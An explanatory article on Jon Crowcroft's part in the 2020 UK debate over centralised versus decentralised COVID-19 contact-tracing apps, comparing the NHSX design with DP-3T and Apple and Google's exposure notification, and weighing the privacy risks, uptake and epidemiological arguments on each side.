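# Jon Crowcroft on centralised and decentralised COVID-19 contact tracing

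## What were the two designs for a contact-tracing app, and how did they work?

Jon Crowcroft is the Marconi Professor of Communications Systems at the University of Cambridge. In 2020 he joined the public debate over how the UK's COVID-19 contact-tracing app should handle its users' data, a question directly related to his own field. The Royal Society, in *Professor Jon Crowcroft FREng FRS*, credits him with founding opportunistic networking, in which devices choose how to pass data along using whatever connections they have at the time. About a decade before that debate, he had also co-led FluPhone, a Cambridge study that used phones' Bluetooth radios to record who came near whom.

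Contact tracing means finding the people whom an infected person may have infected and telling them, so that they can isolate or take a test. Health workers normally do this by interview, but by March 2020 many countries had more cases than their interviewers could handle. Interviews also miss contacts whom the infected person can't name, such as a stranger on the bus. Speed mattered too, because about half of all transmission happens in the two or three days before symptoms start, according to estimates cited in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020). A contact-tracing app records nearby phones so that people can be warned if someone they were near turns out to be infected.

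In a centralised contact-tracing app, an infected user uploads a record of the phones that were near theirs, and a server determines whom to warn. In a decentralised app, an infected user uploads only the keys to the codes their own phone sent, and every other phone checks whether it received any of those codes. NHSX, the digital unit of the UK health service, built a centralised app. A group of mostly European academics published a decentralised protocol called DP-3T, and Google and Apple built a decentralised system called exposure notification into their phones.

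The labels "centralised" and "decentralised" are a little misleading. Serge Vaudenay pointed out in *Centralized or Decentralized?* (2020) that both designs normally keep the record of encounters on the phone until a user reports an infection, and that both need a central server to send out warnings. They differ in what the infected user uploads and where the matching happens.

### Bluetooth and changing codes

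An app that had to be ready within weeks could only use sensors that people's phones already had. Designers proposed Bluetooth, ultrasound and satellite positioning. In *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, a later review of their own work, Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022) explain that most projects settled on Bluetooth, largely because access to the microphone and to location data raised privacy worries. Bluetooth signals have a short range, so a phone that picks one up has evidence that another phone was close, but no record of where.

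Each phone with the app sends out a code that looks like a random string of digits, and stores the codes it receives. If a phone always sent the same code, anyone with a few receivers around a town could track its owner. So the phone regularly switches to a new code that looks unrelated to the old one to a bystander. It does this about every 15 minutes in Google and Apple's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) and every 24 hours in the NHSX app.

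The designs differ largely in who can link those codes. In the NHSX app, whoever ran the server could link any codes that reached it, for every user. In a decentralised app, only the phone can link its own codes until its owner tests positive and publishes the keys. Anyone can then link the codes that each key produces.

A code on its own shows only that two phones were within radio range. To estimate how close they were, the receiving phone compares the strength of the signal on arrival with the transmission power, which the sending phone includes in its message. The more strength the signal has lost, the greater the likely distance. Repeated readings show how long the encounter lasted. The phone or the server combines closeness and duration into a score, and the health authority sets the score above which a person gets a warning. The score is only a proxy for risk because, as Troncoso and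 colleagues note in the DP-3T paper, a long exposure does not mean that the virus passed from one person to the other.

### The NHSX app

Ian Levy (2020), technical director of the government's computer-security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the centralised design in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*. NHSX was still changing the software then, so the figures date from early May 2020.

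When the app was installed, it registered with a server. The user typed in the first part of their postcode but did not have to give a name. The server gave the phone a random 128-bit number (the InstallationID) that stayed with that copy of the app. It also gave the phone a secret key that the two shared, and the server's public key, which lets a phone encrypt a message that only the server can read.

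Every 24 hours the phone made a new code out of its permanent number. It generated a fresh pair of keys for the day, combined the private one with the server's public key to get a shared secret *Z*, and derived an encryption key from *Z*. With that key it encrypted a short message *m*:

*m* = start date ‖ end date ‖ InstallationID ‖ country code

where ‖ means "followed by". The code that went out over Bluetooth contained the encrypted message and the phone's public key for the day. Another phone could store it but not read it. The server could combine the phone's public key with its own private key, arrive at the same *Z*, and recover the InstallationID. In some other centralised systems, Singapore's among them, the server made up the codes and sent them to the phones. NHSX let each phone make its own, in a form that the server could always open.

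When two phones came into range, they connected, exchanged codes, and measured each other's signal strength every eight seconds. Once the connection dropped, each phone logged the date, the code received, the sender's transmission power and clock time, all the signal readings, and the length of the encounter. Log entries expired after 28 days.

The log stayed on the phone until its owner felt ill. The user then answered a set of questions about symptoms and could choose to upload the log, in a single batch. There was no need to wait for a test result. The server did the rest:

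1. It decrypted the log with the uploader's secret key and checked that nobody had tampered with it.
2. It opened each stored code and recovered the InstallationID of the phone that had sent it.
3. It adjusted the signal readings for the model of phone, since models differ in how well they receive, and turned them into rough distances.
4. It scored each encounter with an epidemiological model and dropped the ones that carried little risk.
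5. It sent a notification to each remaining phone through Firebase, Google's messaging service.

Staff were to review some batches of warnings before release, partly to catch faked reports. Recipients learned that they might have been near someone with symptoms, but not who it was. If too few of them reported symptoms over the next few days, NHSX could conclude that the first report was probably mistaken and tell them to stop isolating.

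### DP-3T and exposure notification

In DP-3T, by contrast, the infected user's upload reveals the codes that their own phone sent and none of the codes it received.

The DP-3T paper describes three versions. In the simplest, each phone starts from a random secret seed, and every day replaces the seed by putting it through a hash function *H*, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and infeasible to reverse:

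SKₜ = *H*(SKₜ₋₁)

Here SKₜ is the seed from which the phone generates all its codes for day *t*. If each code lasts *L* minutes, the phone needs *n* = (24 × 60)/*L* codes a day, or 96 if each lasts 15 minutes. It sends them in random order. It stores each code it receives with the signal measurement and the date. Received codes and the phone's own seeds stay on the phone for 14 days.

After a positive test, the health authority authorises an upload. The phone then sends the server the seed for the first day the user was probably infectious, and that date. One seed is enough because anyone who has it can run *H* forwards to regenerate every code the phone has sent since that day. *H* can't be run backwards, so the seed doesn't reveal codes from earlier days. The phone then deletes the seed and starts from a new random one, so its future codes stay unlinkable.

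Every other phone downloads the seed, regenerates the infected user's codes for each day, and compares them with its own stored list. A match counts only if the phone received the code before the seed became public, which stops a prankster from using a published seed to broadcast codes that would count as matches. The phone adds up the exposure from all the matches and shows a warning if the total passes the threshold. It doesn't report the result to the server, and the health authority learns of it only if the person chooses to get in touch.

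The simple version needs only about 36 bytes of data for each patient. A second version uses a separate secret for every 15-minute code and lets the user leave out sensitive hours. It publishes the codes in a scrambled form, so that a phone can look up a code it received but nobody can tell which codes belong to the same person. This protection requires more bandwidth. Troncoso and colleagues calculated that at Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day, each phone would have had to download 17.29 megabytes a day, compared with 0.19 for the simple version. A third version falls between the two, with a new seed every few hours.

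Exposure notification closely resembles that third version, with a fresh seed once a day. Under Google and Apple's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), the phone generates a new random 16-byte key every 24 hours instead of deriving each key from the last. From the daily key it produces the changing codes, called "rolling proximity identifiers", by encrypting the number of the current ten-minute interval. A user who tests positive and consents uploads the keys for the days on which they could have exposed others, for example the last 14. Other phones fetch the keys, regenerate 144 identifiers from each, one for every ten-minute interval in the day, and look for matches recorded within two hours of the expected time. Each phone also sends its transmission power in encrypted form with the identifier, and a receiving phone can read it only after the sender has published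 the key.

Because the daily keys are independent, publishing them links a user's codes within each day but not from one day to the next. In the simple version of DP-3T, publishing a single seed links the user's codes across the whole infectious period. Google and Apple built the system into the phones' operating systems, where the iPhone's limits on background Bluetooth did not restrict it. They left health authorities to build apps on top of it.

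### An example with four people

Suppose Amina, Ben, Chloe and Dev all have the app. On Monday Amina sits next to Ben, a stranger, for 40 minutes on a train, and later has a long lunch with Chloe. On Tuesday Ben spends the afternoon working beside Dev, and on Wednesday Chloe visits Dev. Amina and Dev never meet, and neither do Ben and Chloe. Then Amina comes down with COVID-19.

With the NHSX app, she reports her symptoms and uploads her log, which contains the codes from Ben's and Chloe's phones. With a decentralised app, she waits for a positive test and then uploads her keys. If both of Monday's encounters score above the threshold, either app warns Ben and Chloe but not Dev. The two designs leave each party with quite different information.

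| | Centralised design (NHSX) | Decentralised design (DP-3T, exposure notification) |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Amina's InstallationID and her symptoms; Ben's and Chloe's InstallationIDs; when, for how long and roughly how close each was to her; a postal district for all three | Amina's keys and their dates; nothing about Ben or Chloe |
| Ben and Chloe | A warning that someone near them has reported symptoms, with no name | A warning that someone near them has tested positive, with no name; Amina's keys, in the data their phones download |
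| Dev | Nothing | No warning; his phone downloads Amina's keys and finds no match |
| Amina | Nothing about who got a warning | Nothing about who got a warning |

Ben and Chloe might still guess that Amina prompted the warning. If Chloe had seen only Amina for a fortnight, the warning would identify Amina under either design; Levy gave the similar case of a woman whose only contact outside her family is her carer. The decentralised design gives Ben another way to identify Amina. The ordinary app does not tell him when the encounter took place, but if he ran altered software that recorded exactly when it received each code, he could match Amina's published keys to the Monday train and try to remember who sat beside him. Under a centralised design, he would have to register many accounts, use each for a short time, and see which one got the warning.

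A week later Ben falls ill and reports it. Under the decentralised design, the server now has two sets of keys with nothing to connect them. Under the NHSX design, it has part of a social graph, a record of who met whom. Amina's report supplied two of the four encounters, hers with Ben and hers with Chloe. Ben's log repeats his encounter with Amina and adds a third, with Dev. Chloe's visit to Dev is still missing because an encounter reaches the server only when at least one of the two people reports.

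The graph is therefore partial, as Vaudenay stressed in reply to claims that centralised systems reveal the social graph outright. It also includes people who have reported nothing, such as Dev, who is now two steps from Amina, though he has never met her. Troncoso and colleagues observed that such a graph grows quickly, because every new case uploads a full contact history and the server can join histories that share a person.

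The graph represents people as random numbers, and the two sides disagreed over whether anyone could turn those numbers back into names. Levy judged that a postal district of several thousand properties and a list of encounters were not enough to identify someone, and that the risk would arise if NHSX later added more data. Troncoso and colleagues argued that such graphs are easy to re-identify, because someone who already has part of the same network with names attached can match it to the graph.

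### March to early May 2020

Most of these dates come from *COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing UK*, a timeline by PETRAS, a UK research centre for the security of connected devices.

- 11 March: the software company Go Pivotal won a £500,000 contract to develop the NHS app. A second contract, for £1.3 million, followed on 23 March.
- 18 March: NHSX announced that it was looking into whether an app could help to track the virus.
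- 3 April: the DP-3T group published the first version of its protocol.
- 10 April: Apple and Google announced their joint system, at first under the name "Contact Tracing". They changed it to "Exposure Notification" about two weeks later.
- 12 April: Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, announced the NHS app at the government's daily press briefing and said that it would rely on users reporting their own symptoms.
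- 19 April: hundreds of researchers, Crowcroft among them, put their names to an international statement favouring decentralised designs.
- 23 April: NHSX tested the app at RAF Leeming, an air force base in Yorkshire, where 300 personnel and their families acted out a shopping trip.
- 24 April: NHSX, in *Digital contact tracing* (2020), promised a launch within weeks, and said that later versions would let users volunteer extra information to help find hotspots.
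- 29 April: Apple and Google released a first version of exposure notification to developers. On the same day 177 UK security and privacy researchers published a letter to NHSX.
- 4 May: the NCSC published Levy's technical paper.
- 5 May: the NCSC, in a statement that WiredGov (2020) carried, said that the app would launch that week on the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England.

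## What did Crowcroft's flu study and the April 2020 statement argue?

### FluPhone

FluPhone grew out of work at Cambridge in 2007 on a way for phones to pass data directly to one another without the internet. The group doing this work needed to know how often people's phones come near each other, so it started measuring. Epidemiologists who had modelled SARS, the coronavirus that spread in 2003, wanted the same measurements, because until then they had worked with small networks that they made up or pieced together from people's diaries. Eiko Yoneki, the Cambridge computer scientist who built FluPhone, gave this history in a summary of the *FluPhone Project* early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

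The study ran from 2009 to 2011. The researchers wanted to predict how people change their behaviour during an epidemic, according to the University of Cambridge's web page *FluPhone Project*. Avoiding public transport or staying home from work might cost the economy more than the illness does, and there was little evidence that some of these precautions work.

Volunteers installed an app that periodically searched for nearby Bluetooth devices, and they could use it to report flu-like symptoms. Each phone sent about 1.5 megabytes of encrypted data a day, including a record of contacts, to a research server in Cambridge, whether or not anyone was ill. FluPhone was in this respect more centralised than the app NHSX built a decade later, which kept a user's log on the phone until the user reported symptoms.

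The researchers also simulated epidemics with a "virtual disease", a message that passed from one volunteer's phone to another's when they met. Volunteers could follow its spread around Cambridge on a website. Bluetooth detected phones about 5 metres away, which Yoneki considered too imprecise for flu, and the team later switched to radio tags. Yoneki thought 5 metres might be good enough for COVID-19.

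Since the researchers held everyone's contacts, privacy depended on their rules for handling the data. The team wrote almost 50 pages of ethics documents. Volunteers had to register and consent, and those under 16 also needed a parent's consent. The researchers did not ask for names at registration, removed email addresses and phone identifiers before analysis, and promised to destroy all the data after 1 August 2013.

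It is unclear whether that data included locations. According to the project page, the app collected GPS coordinates on phones that had a GPS module. Yoneki wrote that FluPhone did not use GPS or record locations, and that common phones lacked GPS in 2011. The researchers' information for volunteers mentions only Bluetooth contacts and symptoms.

Few people joined, even though the team offered a £5 credit to pay-as-you-go users and a prize draw for a smartphone. Yoneki recalled that the public stage fell outside term, flu was not in the news, mobile data cost money and many phones couldn't run the app. In *Appified* (2020), the journalist Wendy Grossman credited FluPhone with helping to identify superspreaders who had no symptoms. That is hard to reconcile with Yoneki's account, in which the phones collected data reliably but epidemiologists would have needed far more of it to build dependable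 models.

Yoneki concluded from the study that a record of who met whom, known as a social graph, is valuable. Epidemiologists would need one to see how long people spend together, whether a few individuals account for most contacts, and who links groups that otherwise never mix. Health workers would need one to follow an infection through contacts of contacts and to map hotspots.

### Crowcroft's posts before the statement

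On 21 March, Crowcroft wrote on his blog (*attention deficit misorder*, 2020) that epidemic models built on averages do not capture how unevenly people meet. Some people have far more contacts than others or connect separate groups, so social distancing is especially important for them. He also praised Singapore's new app for its "good privacy properties", although that app was centralised.

On 10 April, the day Apple and Google announced their system, Crowcroft asked how someone might abuse it or DP-3T. Suppose the police wanted to find everyone who had attended a protest with a particular person. They could force that person to trigger the warnings that normally follow a positive test, then force other people to reveal whether they had received a warning. Crowcroft thought this far-fetched. The warnings carry no location or precise time, protesters could switch the app off, and coercion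 on that scale would become visible.

Crowcroft took well-meant extensions of the app more seriously. An employer might require the app to hold proof of a negative test, or might treat a worker who ignored a warning as being in breach of contract. A decentralised design does not rule out this kind of mission creep.

### The Joint Statement of 19 April

Nine days later, Crowcroft and about 300 other researchers signed the Joint Statement on Contact Tracing. HGI, a German security institute, reprinted it with the signatories' names in *Researchers publish Joint Statement on privacy-friendly "Corona Tracing App"* (2020), which lists Crowcroft among those from the UK.

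The signatories accepted that apps might help human contact tracers. They preferred Bluetooth to GPS, which they considered too inaccurate and too revealing. They objected mainly to any system that would let someone reconstruct the social graph, because a government, company or hacker could use it to spy on people's real-world activities. They wanted such systems "rejected without further discussion".

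Even if the health service has good intentions, once the data exists, a later government can find another use for it, or a hacker can steal it. The signatories therefore asked for systems that protect privacy by design, so that users need not trust whoever runs them. They also argued that an app makes a difference only if enough people install it, and that people who fear surveillance won't.

They set out four principles:

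1. An app may serve only to contain COVID-19, and must not be able to collect more data than that requires.
2. Its makers must open the protocol and the code to public analysis, including any parts that companies supply, and document what data they keep, where and for how long.
3. Where there are several ways to build a feature, they must choose the most private. They may depart from this only if the app needs it to work more effectively, and then with a clear justification and an end date.
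4. People must be free to refuse the app, and the authorities must be able to switch it off and delete all the data when the crisis ends.

The signatories applauded Google and Apple for building Bluetooth tools that did not need a central database of private information. They complained that some designers of centralised systems were pressing the two companies to open up their phones so the systems could capture more data.

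Crowcroft's signature endorses a text that others may have drafted, so it is unclear how much of the argument can be attributed to him. The statement also had close ties to DP-3T, one of the competing designs, since all seven press contacts were DP-3T authors. Vaudenay pointed out that none of the four principles mentions decentralisation. The preference for decentralisation comes from the passage on the social graph and from an appendix that names four decentralised protocols as examples. Someone who agreed with the principles could still defend a central server under the exception in the third. A central server that can build a social graph is much harder to reconcile with the statement's demand to reject such systems outright. Sixteen days after the statement, Crowcroft published a case for the NHSX server.

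Crowcroft's post of 20 April, the day after the statement, already had a different emphasis. He agreed that Google and Apple had offered "a more ethical way forward", but he judged apps against manual contact tracing, in which staff learn the names of a patient's contacts, rather than against an ideal of revealing nothing. He argued that under ordinary medical ethics, a new technology is acceptable if it is at least as good as the existing treatment. To limit mission creep, he wanted a mix of technology, regulation and law, including an end date, and he told critics to read up on how clinical trials handle the problem. FluPhone had relied on similar safeguards.

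He also disagreed about uptake. Crowcroft had estimated on 10 April that tracing would need to cover 40% or more of people out and about to hold the epidemic down, but he thought that any number of users would help. In the later post he added that an app used by only a few per cent of the population would help epidemiologists to measure infection rates between groups and learn about carriers without symptoms, which he called the "original purpose" of contact tracing. This matters for the first principle, because collecting data to model the epidemic is not mission creep if modelling is part of an app's purpose. Vaudenay thought the only legitimate purpose was to alert people at risk.

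### The UK letter of 29 April

On 28 April Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, gave evidence on the app to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The next day UK security and privacy researchers published an open letter, which Computing reprinted in *Privacy experts express serious concern at NHSX COVID-19 contact tracing app*. The reprint leaves out the signatories' names, and it is unconfirmed whether Crowcroft signed. Verdict counted 173 signatories and the Jersey Evening Post 177.

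The researchers repeated the warnings about mission creep and the social graph, and were "particularly unnerved" by a declaration that NHSX was aiming to build such a graph. But they asked for less than the international signatories had. They wanted systems that could reconstruct invasive information to be "fully justified", so a health service could still try to justify one. They had heard conflicting advice about how much data public health teams needed, and wanted those teams to show publicly why each item was necessary and not just convenient.

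They also asked NHSX to immediately publish its data protection impact assessment (a formal study of the risks to users' data), explain how it would phase out the app, and promise never to hold a database that could identify users other than those who reported an infection.

An NHSX spokesperson told Verdict that no database would allow anyone to identify users, and that NHSX would close the app after the pandemic. The spokesperson said NHSX would delete the data that users had shared but keep some for research, subject to legal and ethical considerations. This exception did not meet the international statement's fourth principle, which called for all data to be deleted. Unlike FluPhone, NHSX also gave users no fixed date for deleting the data it kept.

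### What decentralised apps reveal about infected users

In the April statement, the signatories said that decentralised apps reveal nothing about uninfected users, but they did not discuss what the apps reveal about infected users. Vaudenay, writing in early May, considered these disclosures the main weakness of decentralised designs.

A curious passenger like Ben, running altered software on the train, could identify a few patients from their published keys. Vaudenay was more worried about organisations. A hotel could put a Bluetooth receiver at reception and store each guest's code beside the name on the booking. A shop could do the same at the till when customers show a loyalty card. Either could check its list against the published keys and sell the results to an insurer. Someone could also pair a receiver with a security camera, and programmers had already demonstrated a working prototype.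 Nobody would notice, because the receiver only picks up signals and the keys are public.

Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged that a technically skilled user could identify infected contacts, but regarded this as an inherent limitation of both centralised and decentralised designs. Vaudenay replied that an attacker needs dummy accounts to do this with a centralised app, and that the server's operator can make these hard to create. ROBERT, a centralised protocol from French and German researchers, deactivates an account once it receives a warning, so identifying 100 patients takes at least 100 accounts.

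The DP-3T team proposed that phones send each code in pieces, so that a distant receiver would probably miss some. Vaudenay doubted that this would work against a good antenna. Splitting the codes would help even less against a receiver on a hotel's front desk, because guests stand close to it while they check in.

He also showed that the police could repurpose a decentralised app. If a sensor near a burglary picked up a code, officers could search suspects' phones for the key that produced it, since each phone keeps its keys for about two weeks.

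Vaudenay replied that a central server obtains only part of the social graph, but his argument relied mostly on ROBERT, in which phones submit each contact separately through an anonymous channel. If the channel works, the server can identify who is at risk but not who met whom. The NHSX app lacked this protection. A phone uploaded its whole log in one batch, and the server could identify the phone. The signatories' objection was therefore stronger against the UK's app than against ROBERT. *Contact Tracing* (2020), an overview of the cyber risks, describes exposure of the social graph as probably the most serious privacy risk even for ROBERT. People are so closely connected that the contacts of a modest number of patients can soon cover much of the population.

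A central server exposes more people, but only to its operator or an intruder, whereas a decentralised app exposes only patients who report, but to anyone who had a receiver nearby. Vaudenay concluded that neither design protected privacy acceptably and that ranking them was subjective. He conceded that decentralised designs were clearly better at preventing people from being tracked, and centralised designs clearly better at preventing patients from being identified. The signatories were right about the danger of a central record, but they overstated the protection decentralised protocols offered by presenting them as privacy-preserving.

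Vaudenay also challenged their argument about trust. He compared the value *u* that a privacy-minded person places on using each kind of app, and on reporting an infection through it:

*u*(use, centralised) < *u*(use, decentralised)

*u*(report, centralised) > *u*(report, decentralised)

In the first line, such a person would rather use a decentralised app, which keeps their contacts from the server. In the second, once infected, they would rather report through a centralised one, which does not publish their keys. Vaudenay suspected that anyone worried enough to refuse a centralised app would also refuse to report through a decentralised one. If so, the decentralised app gains users but no extra reports, and it loses reports from people who would have reported only to a central server.

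He had no survey data to support this suspicion, and it is open to doubt. Someone might distrust the government with a list of their friends but not care whether a hotel learns that they had COVID-19. Counting reports also leaves out part of the benefit, because the extra users of a decentralised app still receive warnings and can isolate.

Crowcroft raised a different privacy problem on 14 May. People who receive a warning need a test, and the agency that tests them can see when they arrive. Suppose a town has only one known case, and a dozen people come in for tests over the next few days because their phones warned them. The agency can infer that they are the first patient's contacts, even though no server recorded the encounters. The inference gets weaker as cases increase, and it misses anyone who ignores the warning. But Crowcroft argued that in the UK, the people running the tests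 were basically the same people the decentralised design was supposed to prevent from learning who had met whom.

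## What case did Crowcroft set out for the NHSX central server?

On 5 May 2020, Crowcroft posted "Arguments for NHSX centralised approach to contact tracing" on his blog. The blog is unsigned, but its author calls FluPhone's method "ours" and labels an argument in another post "jon's complaint". Two of Crowcroft's slide decks also cite the 5 May post, under "Why Centralised".

Crowcroft presented the arguments as his own and complained of misinformation about contact-tracing apps. He wrote that a central server allowed several things that were "nigh on impossible" with a decentralised app, and invited supporters of decentralised apps to explain how they would do these things. He defended the NHSX design in the post but never wrote that the UK should choose it.

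He also thought that the app would work on ordinary phones. He rejected critics' claim that the phone would have to be always on, and said that Apple and Google did not block the app's Bluetooth and that the app would drain the battery no faster than wireless earphones do. He admitted that the method was a bit of a hack and might miss some contacts.

Crowcroft's slides, *C-19 Tracker/Tracer Smart Phone Apps*, give a shorter version of the case, with two benefits of sending data to the NHS: better estimates of risk and of how the epidemic spreads, and early detection of hotspots. A later version, *C-19 Tracker/Tracer Apps*, adds tuning the Bluetooth measurements, tracing infections backwards, limiting cascades of warnings and detecting superspreading events. The case rests on these added benefits, because both versions accept that an app can still trace and warn contacts if the data stay on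 the phone, once the NHS has confirmed a positive test and asked the patient for their contact data.

NHSX had already given several of the same reasons. On 28 April Matthew Gould told MPs that the contact graph would let NHSX improve its risk model, spot malicious reports and release people from isolation if the original patient tested negative. The transcript is in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Gould also argued that waiting for Apple and Google to finish their own system would cause a considerable delay.

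### Tuning the warnings

Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist who advised NHSX, told the MPs that the threshold for sending a warning needs continuous checking. Researchers have to find out how many people on each side of the threshold became infected.

Suppose that infected users upload encounters with 5,000 different people. The server warns the 1,000 with the highest scores, and 150 of them later turn out to be infected. So do 80 of the 4,000 it did not warn. Then:

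true positive rate = 150 / (150 + 80) ≈ 65%

false positive rate = 850 / (850 + 3,920) ≈ 18%

The app has warned 65% of the infected contacts and 18% of those who stayed well. If most of the 80 infected contacts it missed scored just below the threshold, lowering the threshold a little would catch many of them. An ROC curve plots the two rates for every possible threshold. Crowcroft wanted to use the same method to improve the questions users answered about their symptoms.

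A decentralised app calculates the score on the phone and doesn't report it. A test centre can count the 150 by asking people whether they received a warning, but it has no easy way to find the 80. Fraser said his group had worked closely with Switzerland, which had chosen a decentralised app, but had not yet found a way to do this evaluation there.

Crowcroft suggested a partial solution on 22 July. When people come for a test because of a warning, staff could ask them for their phone's history of signal readings. He thought this would take longer than analysing a central log but would eventually allow the same recalibration. This method would still miss most people whose scores were too low for a warning, since the app gives them no reason to get tested.

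Central data would have its own problems. The server records an infection only if the person reports it, and people who have received a warning are probably more alert to symptoms. Tuning also can't recover information that the signal doesn't contain. Unlike the virus, Bluetooth passes through walls, so a neighbour in the next flat can look like someone in the same room.

Crowcroft also wanted the risk calculation to take account of the contacts themselves. The NHSX server held little information about them beyond a postal district, so this would have required more personal data. Levy had warned that adding data to the graph would create a risk of identifying people.

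### False alarms

Because NHSX planned to act on symptoms alone, a user with an ordinary cough could send a dozen people into isolation. Crowcroft argued that staff from the manual tracing teams could review such reports and withdraw the warnings, which he thought would be rather hard in a decentralised app.

Levy also worried about attacks. Someone with a cheap computer and a good antenna could collect the codes from phones around a hospital, register a fake phone, and report them all as close contacts. Staff watching the server might notice an unusual burst of warnings and hold them back.

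A fully decentralised system could withdraw warnings if the server that publishes infected users' keys also published a list of withdrawn keys, so that each phone could cancel its own warning. Gould told MPs that this would be very difficult because the warnings would have gone from phone to phone, which overstates the difficulty. It would be much harder for a decentralised system to detect a suspicious report from the pattern of contacts.

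Much of the need for this supervision came from accepting reports without a test. In Fraser's simulations, waiting for a test result gave less control of the epidemic, because people pass the virus on before they have symptoms. The LSE Covid 19 Blog's *The NHS contact tracing app fell foul of privacy concerns* (2021) later made the similar point that a delay of even half a day could make an app ineffective. Tests were also scarce. In July Crowcroft wrote that people often cited the lack of testing as a reason for the centralised design, and he blamed the government for that lack.

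In his 10 April post, Crowcroft passed on a colleague's suggestion for a middle course. Callers to 111, the NHS advice line, would receive an authorisation code if the adviser told them to isolate. Trolls would be easier to identify because they would have to make a call. A decentralised app could use such codes too, so false alarms are a weaker argument for a central server than tuning is.

### Tracing sources and contacts of contacts

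Backward tracing means looking for the person who infected a patient, to find others that person infected. Suppose Amina has the virus without symptoms and infects Ben and Chloe on Monday. Both later fall ill and upload their logs. The NHSX server could detect that both logs list Amina's phone on the same day, and NHSX could ask her to take a test.

DP-3T would probably miss Amina. Ben and Chloe upload keys starting from the first day they were likely to be infectious, which is after they met her, so her phone finds no match. An app could publish keys from earlier days, but then it would also warn people who met Ben before he could infect anyone.

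Ackland and Ackland gave independent support for tracing backwards. In their review of *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* and three related papers, they thought an app would do this reliably, with few false positives while the virus was rare. They were much less impressed by forward tracing. In the scenarios they examined, the app would typically quarantine people with about a 5% chance of being infected, so an average user would go through 20 unnecessary quarantines before catching the virus. According to Fraser, about 15% of the contacts that manual tracers notify are infected.

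Crowcroft's fifth argument was that a central server could also warn contacts of contacts, which might help to stop a small, fast outbreak. Levy said this would need only a change to the server's algorithm. But when Amina reports, the server can warn Dev early only if he or Ben has already uploaded a log, because otherwise it has no record of their afternoon together. Once Ben reports, Dev is a direct contact and either design can warn him, so the benefit is smaller than Crowcroft's brief description suggests.

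### Hotspots and epidemic models

The post promises near real-time detection of hotspots but says that the app collects no location data. The server could still count reports by postal district, or detect that many new patients had been near one another on the same evening, but it couldn't determine whether they had met in a pub or a church. Gould hoped that users of later versions would volunteer the locations of their encounters, and Crowcroft wrote in July that it would be useful to know whether people had met indoors, outdoors or in a vehicle. The hotspot argument is therefore partly a case for collecting more data than the first version did.

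The slides are most enthusiastic about epidemic models, which they say would become "massively better". The simplest kind, called SIR, divides a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), infectious (*I*) and recovered (*R*):

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Here γ is the rate at which infectious people recover, and β is the number of contacts a person has each day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the virus. At the start of an epidemic, each case infects β/γ others on average, so the epidemic grows if β/γ is above 1. Modellers usually have to infer β from case counts. With uploaded logs, they could count the contacts directly and estimate the chance of infection from the share of those contacts who later fell ill.

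Crowcroft wanted these estimates broken down by age and sex, to learn, for example, how often children infect adults. He also wanted to measure infection without symptoms and how long immunity lasts. The NHSX app asked for only part of a postcode at registration, so it could not have supplied the breakdown without further questions. People without symptoms would have no reason to report unless they took a test. Measuring immunity means linking two infections in the same person, perhaps many months apart, but Crowcroft reassured readers in his post that NHSX would delete the data within 30 days.

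People without smartphones would be missing from the data. The slides propose correcting for this with census figures and the distribution of phones, and leaving those people's contacts to manual tracers.

### Does an app need 60% of the population?

Crowcroft rejected the claim that an app is useless unless 60% of the population runs it. He was right that people had misread the figure, which came from Fraser's group. Fraser told MPs that if roughly 60% used the app and followed its advice, that would be enough to control the epidemic, on fairly pessimistic assumptions about other measures. If social distancing continued, lower uptake might be enough. Neither estimate implies that an app with fewer users has no effect.

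The effect falls quickly as uptake drops, though, because an app records an encounter only if both people have it. If a share *u* of the population uses the app and people mix at random, it covers *u*² of encounters, which is 36% at 60% uptake but only about 2% at 15%. Crowcroft pointed out in April that the uptake that matters is among an infected person's family, friends and colleagues. If people who know one another tend to install the app together, it covers more than *u*² of encounters.

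Ackland and Ackland thought that the app needed 75% uptake to succeed, along with high compliance and a stricter definition of a contact than the two-metre rule. They noted that if 75% of Android users installed it, it would be the most popular app that people install themselves, ahead of Facebook. But they too judged the app by whether it would control the epidemic, so their argument doesn't refute Crowcroft's narrower claim. Low uptake does weaken the case for modelling if the few users are unlike everyone else.

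### Law, cryptography and trust

Crowcroft recognised that readers "might baulk" at the social graph. He replied that NHSX would not publish it, that it contained no locations, and that a hacker could re-identify only part of it. He also considered the threat limited in time, because of the promised deletion after 30 days. This last reassurance was doubtful, because Levy's 28-day limit applied to logs on phones, and Gould had told MPs that researchers might keep using uploaded data after the app closed, if users agreed.

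In the slides, Crowcroft answers the worry that the app could become a surveillance tool with "that's why we have GDPR & IPA". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how organisations use personal data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (IPA) sets out when the police and intelligence agencies may intercept communications or obtain data about them, so it both authorises and limits surveillance.

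Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle who had also signed the April statement, told MPs that existing law was not enough. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymised data, and she doubted the usual methods of anonymising would be adequate for data this sensitive. No law clearly stopped employers from requiring the app, either. She had helped to draft a bill to fill these gaps. Gould thought existing law was sufficient, and said that re-identifying the data would be illegal. Edwards also thought any central index of the population's contacts was inherently risky, especially if it outlived the pandemic.

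The slides briefly mention an alternative, secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read in full. Suppose Amina's phone has recorded 7 close encounters and Ben's has recorded 5. Amina's phone splits 7 into 45, 81 and 81, which add up to 207, or 7 if only the last two digits count. It sends one number to each of three organisations. Ben's phone splits 5 into 60, 22 and 23 and sends them out in the same way. Each organisation adds its two numbers and publishes the last two digits of the sum, giving 5, 3 and 4. These add up to 12, the correct total, and no organisation has learned either person's figure.

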